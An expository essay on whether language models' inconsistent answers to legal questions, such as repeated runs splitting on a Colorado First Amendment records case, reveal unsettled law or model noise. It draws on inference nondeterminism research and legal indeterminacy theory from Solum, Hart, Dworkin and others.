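# Inconsistent legal judgments by language models as evidence about legal indeterminacy

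## The inference from inconsistent answers to unsettled law

Many people, including lawyers, now ask large language models legal questions. A model may find for the plaintiff on one run and for the defendant on the next, even when the question is exactly the same. It may also switch sides when someone rewords the question, or base its answer on a court decision that does not exist. Some readers conclude that the law on the question must be unsettled, while others conclude that the models are unreliable and cannot follow law.

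### The Colorado records question

In 1992 Colorado passed a statute requiring anyone who wanted to see criminal justice records to sign a statement promising not to use them for direct solicitation of customers. A Colorado Springs law firm that handled drunk-driving cases and the director of a local alcohol treatment center had been mailing advertisements to people listed in those records. They refused to sign, lost their access and sued the state, arguing that the statute violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

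Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used this dispute to test language models in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They had a language model condense the case to 619 words and change the names, because the original decision was almost certainly in the training data of the models under test. The condensed version sets out the facts, gives the best arguments for each side, and ends with a request to think step by step about which party should prevail. They gave this same text 20 times to each of three leading models of late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o split 12 to 8 between the parties, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 split 11 to 9, and Google's Gemini 1.5 split 10 to 10. They chose this question from a set of 500 because all three models were so unstable on it, so it is an extreme example.

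The answers depended largely on whether the statute restricted speech no more than the state's purpose required, and runs differed on this point. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them.

A lawyer who asked the question only once would have received a reasoned analysis for one side and no hint of the other. What can someone who has seen all 20 answers conclude, and is that conclusion about the First Amendment or about GPT-4o?

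### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Starting from the user's text, called the prompt, the program computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The random draw is called sampling, and a token with a probability of 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token, and each run then continues from a different text.

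How much the random draw matters depends on the temperature, a setting that Anthropic's glossary for developers describes as controlling the randomness of the output. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the choice is not random at all.

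Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had set the temperature to zero. They could only guess why the answers still varied, since the companies do not disclose how they run their models. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a fuller explanation. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer calculating 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20 gets 0 if it does the addition first and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A company's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are nearly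 tied.

In the Colorado test, the models wrote a long analysis before being asked to name the winner, so a tiny difference early in the analysis could lead to a different verdict.

Users of the newest models also cannot always rely on the temperature setting. Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to leave it out of their requests, and some values produce an error.

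### How a court arrives at one

American courts decide such a case from statutes, the Constitution, and precedent. Legislatures enact statutes, and the Constitution overrides a statute where the two conflict. Precedent is the body of earlier decisions. A court must follow the precedents of the courts above it unless it can distinguish them by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases. In the federal system, a district court hears the case first, one of 13 courts of appeals reviews it, and the Supreme Court may then take it.

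The courts of appeals usually sit in panels of three judges. When the three disagree, two of them decide the case and publish a majority opinion, which becomes precedent. The third may publish a dissent, which is not precedent.

That happened with the Colorado statute. In the Tenth Circuit's *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. Colorado* (1994), the federal appeals court for the region ruled for the state by two votes to one. Judge Tacha, writing for the majority, accepted that nobody has a general constitutional right to see government records. But Colorado gave the records to some people and withheld them from others according to what they planned to say, and that brought the First Amendment in. The judges applied a four-part test that the Supreme Court had laid down in 1980 for restrictions on commercial speech:

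1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not mislead.
2. The state must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must be no more extensive than necessary.

The majority spent most of its effort on the fourth part, which the Supreme Court had relaxed in 1989 to require only a "reasonable fit" between the restriction and its purpose. It had to distinguish a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky ban on lawyers' letters to people with a particular legal problem. It reasoned that Colorado had only declined to supply the addresses, without banning any letters, and had an interest in protecting the privacy of the accused.

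Judge Aldisert dissented, starting from a different line of precedent, on the public's right of access to criminal proceedings. Under those cases, a state needs a compelling reason to close the records. He found none, in part because the official county newspaper already printed the same information. The judges' disagreement therefore began with which precedents governed the case, rather than how to apply them. The majority conceded that the case was "not as clear-cut as either side urges."

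In 1998 the federal appeals court for the west coast applied the same four-part test to a similar California law and struck it down, mainly because exceptions for journalists, scholars and others undercut the claim of privacy. A year later, in *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting Publishing Corp* (1999), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices reversed that decision on the narrow ground that the publisher who brought the case could not have the law struck down in all its applications at once. The lower courts could still consider the publisher's other arguments. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, remarked that it was an entirely different question whether a rule that gives access to the press but not to advertisers is really a restriction on speech. A ruling can therefore bind every court in the country and still leave undecided the point a litigant cares about.

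### Two arguments from one set of answers

Inconsistency means different answers to the same legal question, whether they come from one model, several models or several judges. A question is settled if the legal materials allow only one answer. A reader who attributes the 12 to 8 split to unsettled law can state the reasoning as follows.

Argument A:

1. Competent readers of the legal materials agree on the answer to a settled question.
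2. Language models are competent readers of the legal materials.
3. Language models disagree on this question.
4. Therefore this question is unsettled.

The reader who blames the model reasons like this.

Argument B:

1. An agent that follows the law answers the same legal question the same way each time.
2. Language models do not answer the same legal question the same way each time.
3. Therefore language models cannot follow the law.

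Serious writers have defended the outlook behind each argument, though without drawing these exact inferences. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) support the second premise of Argument A, describing the leading AI systems as already competent at reading and reasoning about laws. The skepticism behind Argument B was easy to find a little earlier. In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) warned lawyers that language models predict words without understanding them and so cannot reason about law, though that warning was based on much weaker models than today's.

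Both arguments rely on the observation that GPT-4o decided for one party 12 times and for the other 8 times (the third premise of Argument A and the second premise of Argument B). Both infer from this disagreement that something that should have produced agreement is missing. Argument A assumes that the model is a competent reader, which rules out the possibility that the model is at fault and leaves only the law to explain the disagreement. Argument B assumes that a faithful reader has only one answer to give, which rules out the possibility that the law permits both answers and leaves only the model to explain it. Anyone who accepts either argument has therefore excluded the other explanation before looking at any evidence.

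Comparisons with human judges give some support to both lines of thought. Judge Aldisert's dissent naturally suggests that the case was hard, and few lawyers would read it as proof that judges cannot follow law. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also recall James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a difficult child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Virginia's Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench. The custody case may well have been as hard as the Colorado one, but that did not excuse the coin toss. A model that splits 12 to 8 resembles a divided panel if its runs are treated as separate readers, but it resembles Judge Shull if they are treated as a single reader.

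The two explanations can both be true. Mik held that many legal questions have more than one answer and that the models do not understand what they write.

### What can change an answer

At least five things can lie behind a changed answer, and the Colorado question offers a plausible instance of each.

- The law may be open. If the precedents support both the majority and the dissent, a perfectly competent reader could write either opinion. Legal theorists have several accounts of what such indeterminacy amounts to.
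- Facts may be missing. The condensed question gives no year, so it does not tell a reader whether the Supreme Court's 1999 decision counts. It also mentions "conflicting claims" about whether local news sources carried the same information, whereas according to the dissent Colorado had conceded that the county newspaper did. A reader has to fill such gaps by assumption and may assume one thing today and another tomorrow.
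- The model may not know the law. The prompt names several precedents but not the 1980 decision with the four-part test, nor the 1989 decision that softened it. The models had to supply these from training. One that had retained the strict wording of 1980 and not the softer reading of 1989 would lean toward the advertisers for no good legal reason.
- The wording may matter when it should not. A change of answer that comes from rewording, where the legal question stays the same, is prompt sensitivity. It could arise here from the order of the two sides' arguments or from the invented names.
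- Chance in the computation may decide, through the random draw of tokens or through rounding on a busy server.

Model noise is variation in answers that comes from the model or how it is run rather than from the law. The computing lottery is the clearest example, and prompt sensitivity is another.

These causes can act together, and they do not all operate at the same level. When a researcher resamples, giving the same model the identical text again, the wording, the facts and what the model has learned all stay the same, so only chance can make the answers differ. But chance also operated on the other questions in the experiment, and GPT-4o gave the same answer all 20 times on most of them. Researchers therefore also need to explain why the model was so close to a tie on this question that chance could change its answer. Unsettled law would produce a near tie, but so would a missing fact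 or a precedent the model had learned imperfectly, even on a question that any specialist would regard as settled.

The difference matters in practice for law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, that are designed to refuse illegal actions even when the person they work for wants them. Such an agent has to decide what the law requires before it can refuse anything. Suppose a Colorado records office had put one in charge of requests in 1993, and two law firms had asked for the same list of names without signing the statement. Suppose the agent had released the list to one firm and refused the other. The release broke the statute if the statute was valid, but refusing also carried a risk, because it violated the Constitution if the statute was void. If the statute's validity was unsettled, the agent treated two like requests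 differently without clearly breaking any law. If it was settled, one of the two responses was illegal, and the agent would keep giving that response in some share of its runs.

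## What it means for law to be indeterminate

Whether the records office's agent broke the law depends on whether the law required one answer. Legal theorists have long disagreed about how often it does. They disagreed most fiercely in the 1980s, when the critical legal studies movement, a loose group of mostly left-wing American law professors, argued that judges can justify almost any decision they like. Much of the vocabulary scholars now use comes from Solum's (1987) reply to that movement, *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*.

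### Solum's definitions

Solum compares two sets of results for a given case. The first contains all imaginable results, meaning every order a judge could issue, "however ridiculous or improbable." The second contains the results that a judge can square with the legal materials (constitutions, statutes and case law) taken as a whole. He then defines three terms:

- The law is *determinate* with respect to a case if and only if the second set contains one and only one result.
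- The law is *indeterminate* with respect to a case if and only if the second set is identical with the first.
- The law is *underdeterminate* with respect to a case if and only if the second set is a nonidentical subset of the first, which means that it leaves out some imaginable results.

Read literally, the last definition also covers determinate cases, since a set with one acceptable result excludes all others. Solum evidently means it to cover only cases with two or more acceptable results.

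Suppose a city prosecutes a woman for driving her car through a park. The judge could conceivably acquit her, fine her any amount, send her to prison or order her to give her house to the mayor. If the bylaw sets a $50 fine for driving in the park and she has no defense, the law is determinate, because the judge has to convict her and fine her $50. If the bylaw instead sets a fine of between $50 and $100, the law is underdeterminate, because the judge can choose any amount in that range but cannot acquit her or take her house. The law would be indeterminate only if the bylaw let the judge make any order whatsoever and no other law, including the constitution, prevented it.

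The woman loses under either of the first two bylaws. Solum calls a case hard when a win for either side would be acceptable. Her case would be hard if she had ridden an electric scooter, the bylaw banned "vehicles," and good legal arguments supported both readings of the word. He also offers a second test based on the stakes, under which a choice between 2 and 20 years in prison would make a case hard even if the defendant were certain to lose. The first test suits experiments in which a model has to name the winner.

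Even a hard case is far from indeterminate. If both opinions in the Colorado records dispute were legally acceptable, the judges could have upheld the statute or struck it down, but they could not have jailed the advertisers for requesting the records. Solum thinks that no case is indeterminate in his strict sense, because even in the hardest case the judgment goes to one of the parties and not to a stranger.

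Many writers use "indeterminacy" more broadly, for any case in which the law does not require one particular result. The broad usage makes sense because once the law permits even two results, the judge has to choose between them on some other ground, which should worry anyone who fears that judges impose their own preferences.

The number of acceptable results also depends on what counts as a result. In 1987 Solum counted only the judge's orders. His *Indeterminacy* (2004), a Legal Theory Lexicon entry for law students, also includes the reasoning of the opinion. On that definition almost every case is underdeterminate, because two judges who agree on the winner will rarely write the same opinion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared only which party the models favored, so their comparison fits the 1987 definition.

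### Can every case go either way?

The strong indeterminacy thesis is that every case is hard and a skilled lawyer can derive any result from existing law. The weak thesis, which few legal scholars dispute, is that this is true of only some cases. Several critical scholars wrote as if they held the strong thesis. In a 1985 article on contract law, Clare Dalton concluded that legal doctrine "is unable to provide determinate answers to particular disputes." David Kairys held that judges ultimately decide on social and political grounds.

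They usually argued from particular doctrines. In 1976, Duncan Kennedy gave an example from contract law. A builder who has agreed on a price demands more money halfway through the job, and the customer promises to pay it. One rule makes the promise unenforceable because the builder gives nothing new in return. Another rule lets a court enforce it by finding that the parties implicitly canceled the old contract and made a new one at the higher price. The two rules cover almost the same situations, so a judge can pick the one that produces the preferred result. In Kennedy's view, the judge is really deciding whether the builder put the customer under duress.

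In that article, Kennedy claimed only that any system of rules and exceptions contains some indeterminacy. The movement made the larger political claim that if the law does not dictate results, the appearance that it does hides choices that tend to favor people who already have power.

One case with a legally wrong outcome is enough to refute the strong thesis, and Solum gives several examples. A homeowner who eats ice cream at home breaks no law, and the first paragraph of Solum's own article does not slander Gore Vidal. In a longer example from the Legal Theory Lexicon, a man named Ben spends a Sunday afternoon at a California beach, reading and talking politics with friends. Nobody could make a valid case that he had monopolized trade in violation of the Sherman Antitrust Act. A court might convict him anyway if a witness lied or the judge were deranged, but the conviction would be legally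 incorrect.

A defender of the strong thesis can add facts, such as that Ben fixed prices with a competitor at the beach. Solum regards this as self-defeating, because if the law were indeterminate, a lawyer could argue for conviction on the original facts.

Another defense is to reinterpret the rule. The Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. Girardeau Spann suggested that the underlying principle might be maturity, so a court could allow a mature 34-year-old to serve. Solum points out that an immature 11-year-old would still be ineligible, so at most Spann's reading turns a determinate rule into an underdeterminate one.

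Some critics then made the narrower claim that all the *important* cases are indeterminate. This is hard to state without circularity, because lawyers tend to call a case important when its outcome is uncertain, and the Supreme Court chooses cases partly for that reason. In the lower courts, parties who know how a court would rule usually settle to save the expense of a trial, so the disputes that reach a judgment are probably underdeterminate more often than legal questions in general. Some disputes reach a judgment for other reasons, such as a litigant's irrational confidence in a hopeless case or uncertainty only about the facts. Still, test questions for language models taken from appellate decisions are likely to include a high proportion of hard ones.

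### The defense from Wittgenstein

Mark Tushnet, another critical scholar, based a more philosophical defense on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. On this view, the wording of a rule cannot by itself settle how people must apply it, because any explanation of the wording consists of more words, which also need interpreting.

Solum illustrates this with a traffic law that requires motor vehicles to stop at a red light. Someone drives a blue Mercedes through the light on a Tuesday. A skeptic can claim, without violating logic, that a blue Mercedes is not a motor vehicle on Tuesdays. If the traffic code defines motor vehicles as wheeled and self-propelled, the skeptic can reply that the round things on a blue Mercedes are not wheels on Tuesdays. Each further definition gives the skeptic another word to reinterpret, so there is always some reading on which the driver complied.

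The usual reply is that people can still follow a rule correctly or incorrectly, because a shared practice sets the standard. The constitutional scholar Frank Michelman gave the example of a traveler who goes in the direction of a signpost's blunt end. The traveler has misread the sign, even though nothing written on it explains how to read it. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who wrote an influential book on Wittgenstein's argument, suggested that people count as having mastered a rule when their responses agree with the community's in enough cases.

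Solum adds a distinction between logical and practical possibility. It is logically possible that you are a brain in a vat, but worrying about it will not change what you do today. The same is true of the blue Mercedes example. But in a hard case, the possibility that the court will rule the other way affects how people plan their business.

This reply preserves easy cases by making them depend on agreement. A skeptic can object that the law then rests only on the fact that people happen to read it the same way. Solum accepts that legal rules get their meaning from a social context, but he sees no point in demanding a fresh justification for what "red light" means each time a court applies the rule.

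Pi still defends the strong thesis in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, arguing that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the set of legally correct outcomes. On this view, any regularity in court decisions must have causes outside the law, such as economic incentives, interest-group politics or social conditioning. In 1984, Joseph Singer similarly suggested that a judge's role, ideology and surroundings can make decisions predictable even though legal arguments do not determine them. Solum objected that Singer never explained how such factors could produce predictable decisions without operating through the rules. The simpler explanation is that judges read the rules and try to stay within them.

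If Singer and Pi are right, a unanimous answer shows only that the readers share a background, not whether the question is settled. This possibility matters for language models because they learn from much the same text.

### Hart's core and penumbra

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a middle position well before the critical scholars wrote. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. He called these the "core of settled meaning" and the debatable instances around them the "penumbra." Judges apply the rule to cases in the core, but it does not decide cases in the penumbra, so there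 they must use discretion and in effect make new law.

Hart expected the core to be large. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he pointed out that large societies govern people by general rules rather than individual instructions. That works only if most people can tell, without further guidance, which acts a rule covers.

In one survey reported in Tobia's *Algorithmic Interpretation* (2024), 97% of ordinary people said a truck is a vehicle, while 45% said a canoe is.

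As Schauer (2008) recounts, the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller answered Hart with the example of a military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet many people would hesitate to say that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that readers have to consider a rule's purpose even in cases that Hart would place in the core. If he is right, a legal question can be hard even when everyone agrees on what each word means.

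### Dworkin's right answer

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, denied that judges in hard cases have to go beyond the law, arguing that the law consists of principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to secure his inheritance under the old man's will, and the state's statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court still refused him the inheritance, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought that this principle was already part of the law and that the judges had a duty to weigh it, so they were not using discretion to invent an exception.

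Legal principles have weight, and they can support opposite outcomes. Critical legal scholars saw a conflict in contract law between individual autonomy and obligations to the community, and inferred that it could not yield consistent answers. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin replied that they had confused competition between principles with contradiction. Two principles can compete in a case, and one can still outweigh the other.

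Dworkin thought that moral principles always help determine what the law is. In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) accepts that law is ultimately a social practice but reaches a similar conclusion. He tentatively defends the view that American law directs the judge to one outcome in all or nearly all cases, leaving aside the choice of remedy. Most legal scholars reject this view, but it has support among judges. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges may not defer to a government agency simply because a statute is ambiguous. The majority reasoned that every statute, however impenetrable, has a "single, best meaning." The dissenting justices thought that Congress's instructions sometimes run out.

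One of Capps's arguments concerns judges like James Shull, who lost his post after tossing a coin in a custody dispute. If the law gives no answer in close cases, it is hard to see what is legally wrong with a coin toss. The philosopher Joseph Raz had answered that judges in such cases have a duty to choose the morally best outcome. Capps replies that if this duty is a legal one, the law has directed them to an outcome.

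The argument does not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that a legal system can require judges to decide by reasoning and still permit either result. Similarly, a university can forbid examiners to toss coins over borderline essays without supposing that each essay has only one correct grade.

### No answer, or an answer that is hard to know

Capps also compares three instructions:

1. Pick any number between 1 and 20.
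2. Guess which number between 1 and 20 a random-number generator has selected.
3. Give the number of squares that a full team of chess pieces occupies.

The first instruction has no right answer. The second has one, but nobody can work it out, and the third has one that anybody who knows chess can find. If 100 people followed the first instruction and another 100 followed the second, both groups would give scattered answers, and the scatter alone would not show which instruction had a right answer. Capps does not think legal questions resemble the second instruction, because a diligent judge can always make at least a minimally educated guess.

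Choi (2024), in *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text*, draws a related distinction between information and determinacy. A judge may find a text unclear because she lacks the information to decide which interpretation is best, or because the text itself is indeterminate. More research helps only in the first case. Choi complains that scholars who study how people use words tend to assume that more data will resolve every unclear text.

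Choi then tried to measure clarity with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. A similarity score close to 1 means that two words are used in similar ways. "Vehicle" and "car" scored 0.794, while "vehicle" and "crutches" scored 0.095. He concluded that the text is frequently indeterminate in real cases. One example was *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for import duties. The question was too close to call by Choi's method, though the justices had unanimously held that tomatoes were vegetables.

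Tobia doubts that a handful of examples can support conclusions about most real cases. He also objects to comparing words out of context. In a sentence about getting around a building with a broken leg, "vehicle" might well include crutches and exclude cars. The scores also varied substantially with the collection of texts Choi used.

Law can be determinate even when its text is indeterminate. A rule of interpretation may settle what the words leave open. For example, one rule has courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused. Choi therefore measured at most one source of legal indeterminacy.

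Other writers include knowability in the definition. Lawson (1996) defines indeterminacy as the extent to which a legal theory cannot provide *knowable* answers to concrete problems. If only one result fits the legal materials but nobody can discover it, the question would be indeterminate for Lawson but determinate under Solum's definition.

Some legal doctrines depend on whether the law is "clear." This can mean that the court is certain of the right answer, or that other readers would predictably arrive at the same one. Either can be true without the other. A tax specialist may be certain about an obscure provision that most lawyers would misread, and lawyers who all rely on one mistaken textbook will predictably agree on the wrong answer. The doctrine's purpose determines which meaning a court needs. For example, American officials who violate someone's rights usually do not have to pay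 damages unless the law was clearly established when they acted. This rule is meant to protect them from rulings they could not have foreseen, so the relevant meaning is predictability.

Asking a model the same question 20 times, or asking 20 lawyers once each, shows how much the answers agree. That agreement is direct evidence about predictability, but it is evidence about correctness only if there is some reason to trust the model or the lawyers.

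### Determinacy varies by field

In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden (2011) sees little sense in asking how determinate the law is overall. He uses "determinacy" to mean that outcomes are constrained and predictable, and argues that it decreases as officials have more choices, such as which laws apply, how to read them and whether to make an exception.

Personal income tax law leaves relatively few questions indeterminate. A fixed body of statutes and regulations governs most returns, and officials generally do not reopen it. Ordinary tax software can therefore apply the rules to a user's figures and reach conclusions that the tax authority routinely accepts. A driver who stays below the speed limit can be similarly confident of obeying the speeding laws.

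Constitutional law is very different. Surden cites a study in which legal experts correctly predicted 59% of Supreme Court decisions, only a little better than chance. A statistical model got 75% right. The model's success also shows a weakness in Surden's definition, because judges may vote predictably because of their ideology, as Singer suggested, and not because the law constrains them.

In 2011 Surden found it hard to imagine a computer satisfactorily deciding most free-speech disputes. Language models now write fluent opinions in such disputes, but free-speech law still leaves as many choices open. The Colorado question comes from a field where Surden would expect even good readers to differ. A 12 to 8 split on a routine tax calculation would be much stronger evidence of a fault in the model.

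### What many competent readers would say

Suppose many competent lawyers independently answered the same legal question. Hart would expect them to agree almost unanimously if the question fell in the core of a rule, and often to split if it fell in the penumbra. A split would therefore be decent evidence that the question had no settled answer. Unanimity would be weaker evidence that it had one, since lawyers with similar values may use their discretion in the same way.

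Critical scholars like Singer would expect lawyers with similar training and politics to agree. Testing their view would require readers with very different commitments. If even those readers agreed that Ben had not violated the Sherman Act, it would be difficult to explain their agreement unless the statute was partly responsible for it.

On Choi's distinction, if the lawyers disagree because they lack information, giving them the missing precedents and facts should bring their answers closer together, but if the text is indeterminate, the disagreement should persist. Surden would add that disagreement should vary by field, with little on tax returns and much more on free speech.

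Dworkin would not accept persistent disagreement as evidence that there is no right answer. On his view, lawyers who know all the precedents can still disagree about which principle carries more weight, and some of them will be wrong. *Riggs v. Palmer* itself produced a dissent. Capps can say much the same about close cases, where the law's guidance is faint and conscientious judges make mistakes.

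Argument A begins with the premise that competent readers agree on the answer to a settled question. Dworkin would reject this premise because he would count almost every hard case as settled, including those on which the best judges in the country divide five to four.

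## Different answers to the identical legal question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew all 500 questions in their experiment from federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented, as in the Colorado case. They left out very short decisions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarize. They also left out lawsuits based on state law, because it differs from state to state.

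OpenAI's o1 model wrote the condensed versions, with instructions to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won. These instructions avoid giving away the answer, but they also make the two sides of every question more evenly matched.

The authors then tested every question the same way they had tested the Colorado one. They asked each of the three models 20 times at temperature zero, with a fixed seed for GPT-4o's random number generator. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

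| Model | Unstable questions out of 500 | Share (95% margin of error) | Answers matching the court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% (± 2.7) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% (± 4.3) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% (± 4.4) | 46.4% |

A question counts as unstable whether its answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions where only one or two answers differed from the rest, while Claude did not. Long questions were no less stable than short ones, except for a slight effect in Gemini.

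The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, chosen to cover the full range of GPT-4o's stability. OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1, so o1 chose its tokens with some randomness, while GPT-4o ran with that randomness turned off. Even so, o1 was unstable on only 14 of the 50 questions (28%), fewer than GPT-4o. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that o1's longer reasoning may lead to more consistent conclusions, though they could not test this.

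The last column of the table is close to what coin tosses would produce. The authors had expected a good model to score slightly above 50%, partly because the winning side probably had somewhat better arguments and partly because the decision had become precedent, which should help similar parties in later cases. They report that GPT-4o and Claude beat chance, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But that margin is calculated as if all 10,000 answers from a model were independent, and the 20 answers to each question are mostly the same. A margin based on the 500 questions is closer to four points, so none of the three models clearly differs from chance.

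### How much 20 runs can detect

Suppose a model finds for the defendant in 5% of its runs on some question. The probability that 20 runs all go to the plaintiff is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the experiment would detect this instability only 64% of the time. If the model found for the defendant in 1% of runs, the experiment would detect the instability 18% of the time.

The percentages in the table are therefore minimums. With more runs, they would probably rise most for GPT-4o and Gemini, since a model with many 19 to 1 splits is likely to have many other questions on which the minority answer happened not to appear. A researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer the model gives 5% of the time, and 299 runs for an answer it gives 1% of the time.

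Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of how evenly a model is divided. GPT-4o's 12 to 8 split on the Colorado question is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. The difference between that split and Claude's 11 to 9 or Gemini's 10 to 10 is too small to show that the models differ.

A lawyer might ask a model the question several times and take the majority answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers had language models repeatedly choose the better of two responses, on mostly non-legal tasks. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. But if a model is equally likely to give either answer, no number of runs will help, because chance decides the majority.

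### Why identical runs diverge

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggested three possible causes: the order in which computers add rounded numbers, small hardware differences between servers, and changes in server load. Later work supports all three and connects them.

Thinking Machines showed that graphics processors, the chips that run language models, do not behave randomly. Its engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one of these chips and got exactly the same result each time. They also ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and got 80 different texts. The variation comes from changes in batch size, which affect the order of the additions. After the engineers rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical.

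Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, examined the point where two runs diverge. In one example, the model was choosing between "know" and "have" as its next word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from there.

They tested four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the 16-bit numbers that companies commonly use to save memory, one model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers, which are much more precise, the variation almost disappeared. The two models trained to reason at length varied more than the other two, because their likeliest next words were often nearly tied and they wrote much longer texts.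 Lengthy reasoning therefore gives rounding errors more chances to change the text, although it also made o1's verdicts steadier.

People who run their own models can now avoid most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program, based on the Thinking Machines work. But according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the Thinking Machines method slows the main calculations by about 20%, and the same prompt can still give a different answer on another type of chip.

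If Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had tested models in such a mode, they would have found no instability, but that would not have settled the First Amendment question. The software would have repeated whichever answer the rounding happened to produce, and the user would have had no sign that the model was close to a tie.

The answer a model repeats when random sampling is switched off is also unlikely to be better. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge whether summaries of news articles were accurate. Switching off random sampling slightly lowered each model's agreement with human judges, while taking the majority answer from three ordinary runs raised it by one to three percentage points.

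There is some direct evidence that verdicts flip when a model is nearly undecided. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which Jev, a model that gives a probability with each verdict, checked five times whether answers met grading criteria. On one set of answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case Jev's average probability was between 40% and 60%. A chatbot's verdict may change more easily because, unlike Jev's, it can follow a long written analysis. Still, an unstable answer is probably a decent sign that the model does not strongly favor either verdict.

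### Is the law the reason for the near ties?

If unsettled law were the main reason for the instability, different models should be unstable on the same questions, and to some extent they were. All three models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions. Given their individual rates of 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4%, we would expect only 11.5 such questions if their instability were unrelated. The 24 questions came from many areas of law. Ten were criminal matters, which make up much of the federal appeals courts' work.

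But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme emphasize that the overlap is small. The correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's score accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in another's. They conclude that most instability is specific to the model. On the face of it, this is strong evidence for model noise, since the law was the same for all three.

The design of the experiment weakens that evidence considerably. Every question concerned a disputed point of law, and a correlation shrinks when the range of cases is narrow. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Suppose the experiment had included 500 more questions, all settled, and all three models had answered them consistently. The models would still have had 24 unstable questions in common, but only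 2.9 would be expected by chance. The overlap would be eight times the number expected by chance instead of twice, even though the models' answers to the original questions were unchanged.

The experiment included no settled legal questions for comparison, so nobody knows whether the models would have answered those consistently. If they had been just as unstable on routine questions, the law would explain little of the instability.

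The large differences in how often the models were unstable also limit how high the correlations can be. Claude was unstable on 53 questions and Gemini on 252. Even if all of Claude's 53 had been among Gemini's 252, the correlation between the two lists would have been only 0.34.

Even the overlap may not come from the law, because all three models read the same summaries. If o1 left out a crucial fact or balanced one case more evenly than another, that could have brought all three close to a tie. The models agreed with one another on the winner 70% to 79% of the time, far more often than they agreed with the courts. The authors suggest that the summaries may have tilted toward one side or that the models may have had similar training. If the summaries tilted, a model's stability may partly reflect how well o1 followed its instructions.

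The best evidence that the law leaves these questions open is the expert review, in which the opposite answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. But this test was fairly easy to pass, because each summary supplied the best arguments for both sides and a model could write a respectable opinion for either by developing them. An expert who reads two such opinions can confirm that both are well argued, but would need to research the law to find out whether a precedent missing from both settles the question.

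Consistent answers are even harder to interpret than inconsistent ones. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times it was asked each of 447 questions that had divided judges. If the law was unsettled in most of those cases, a lawyer who took Claude's consistency as a sign of settled law would usually have been wrong.

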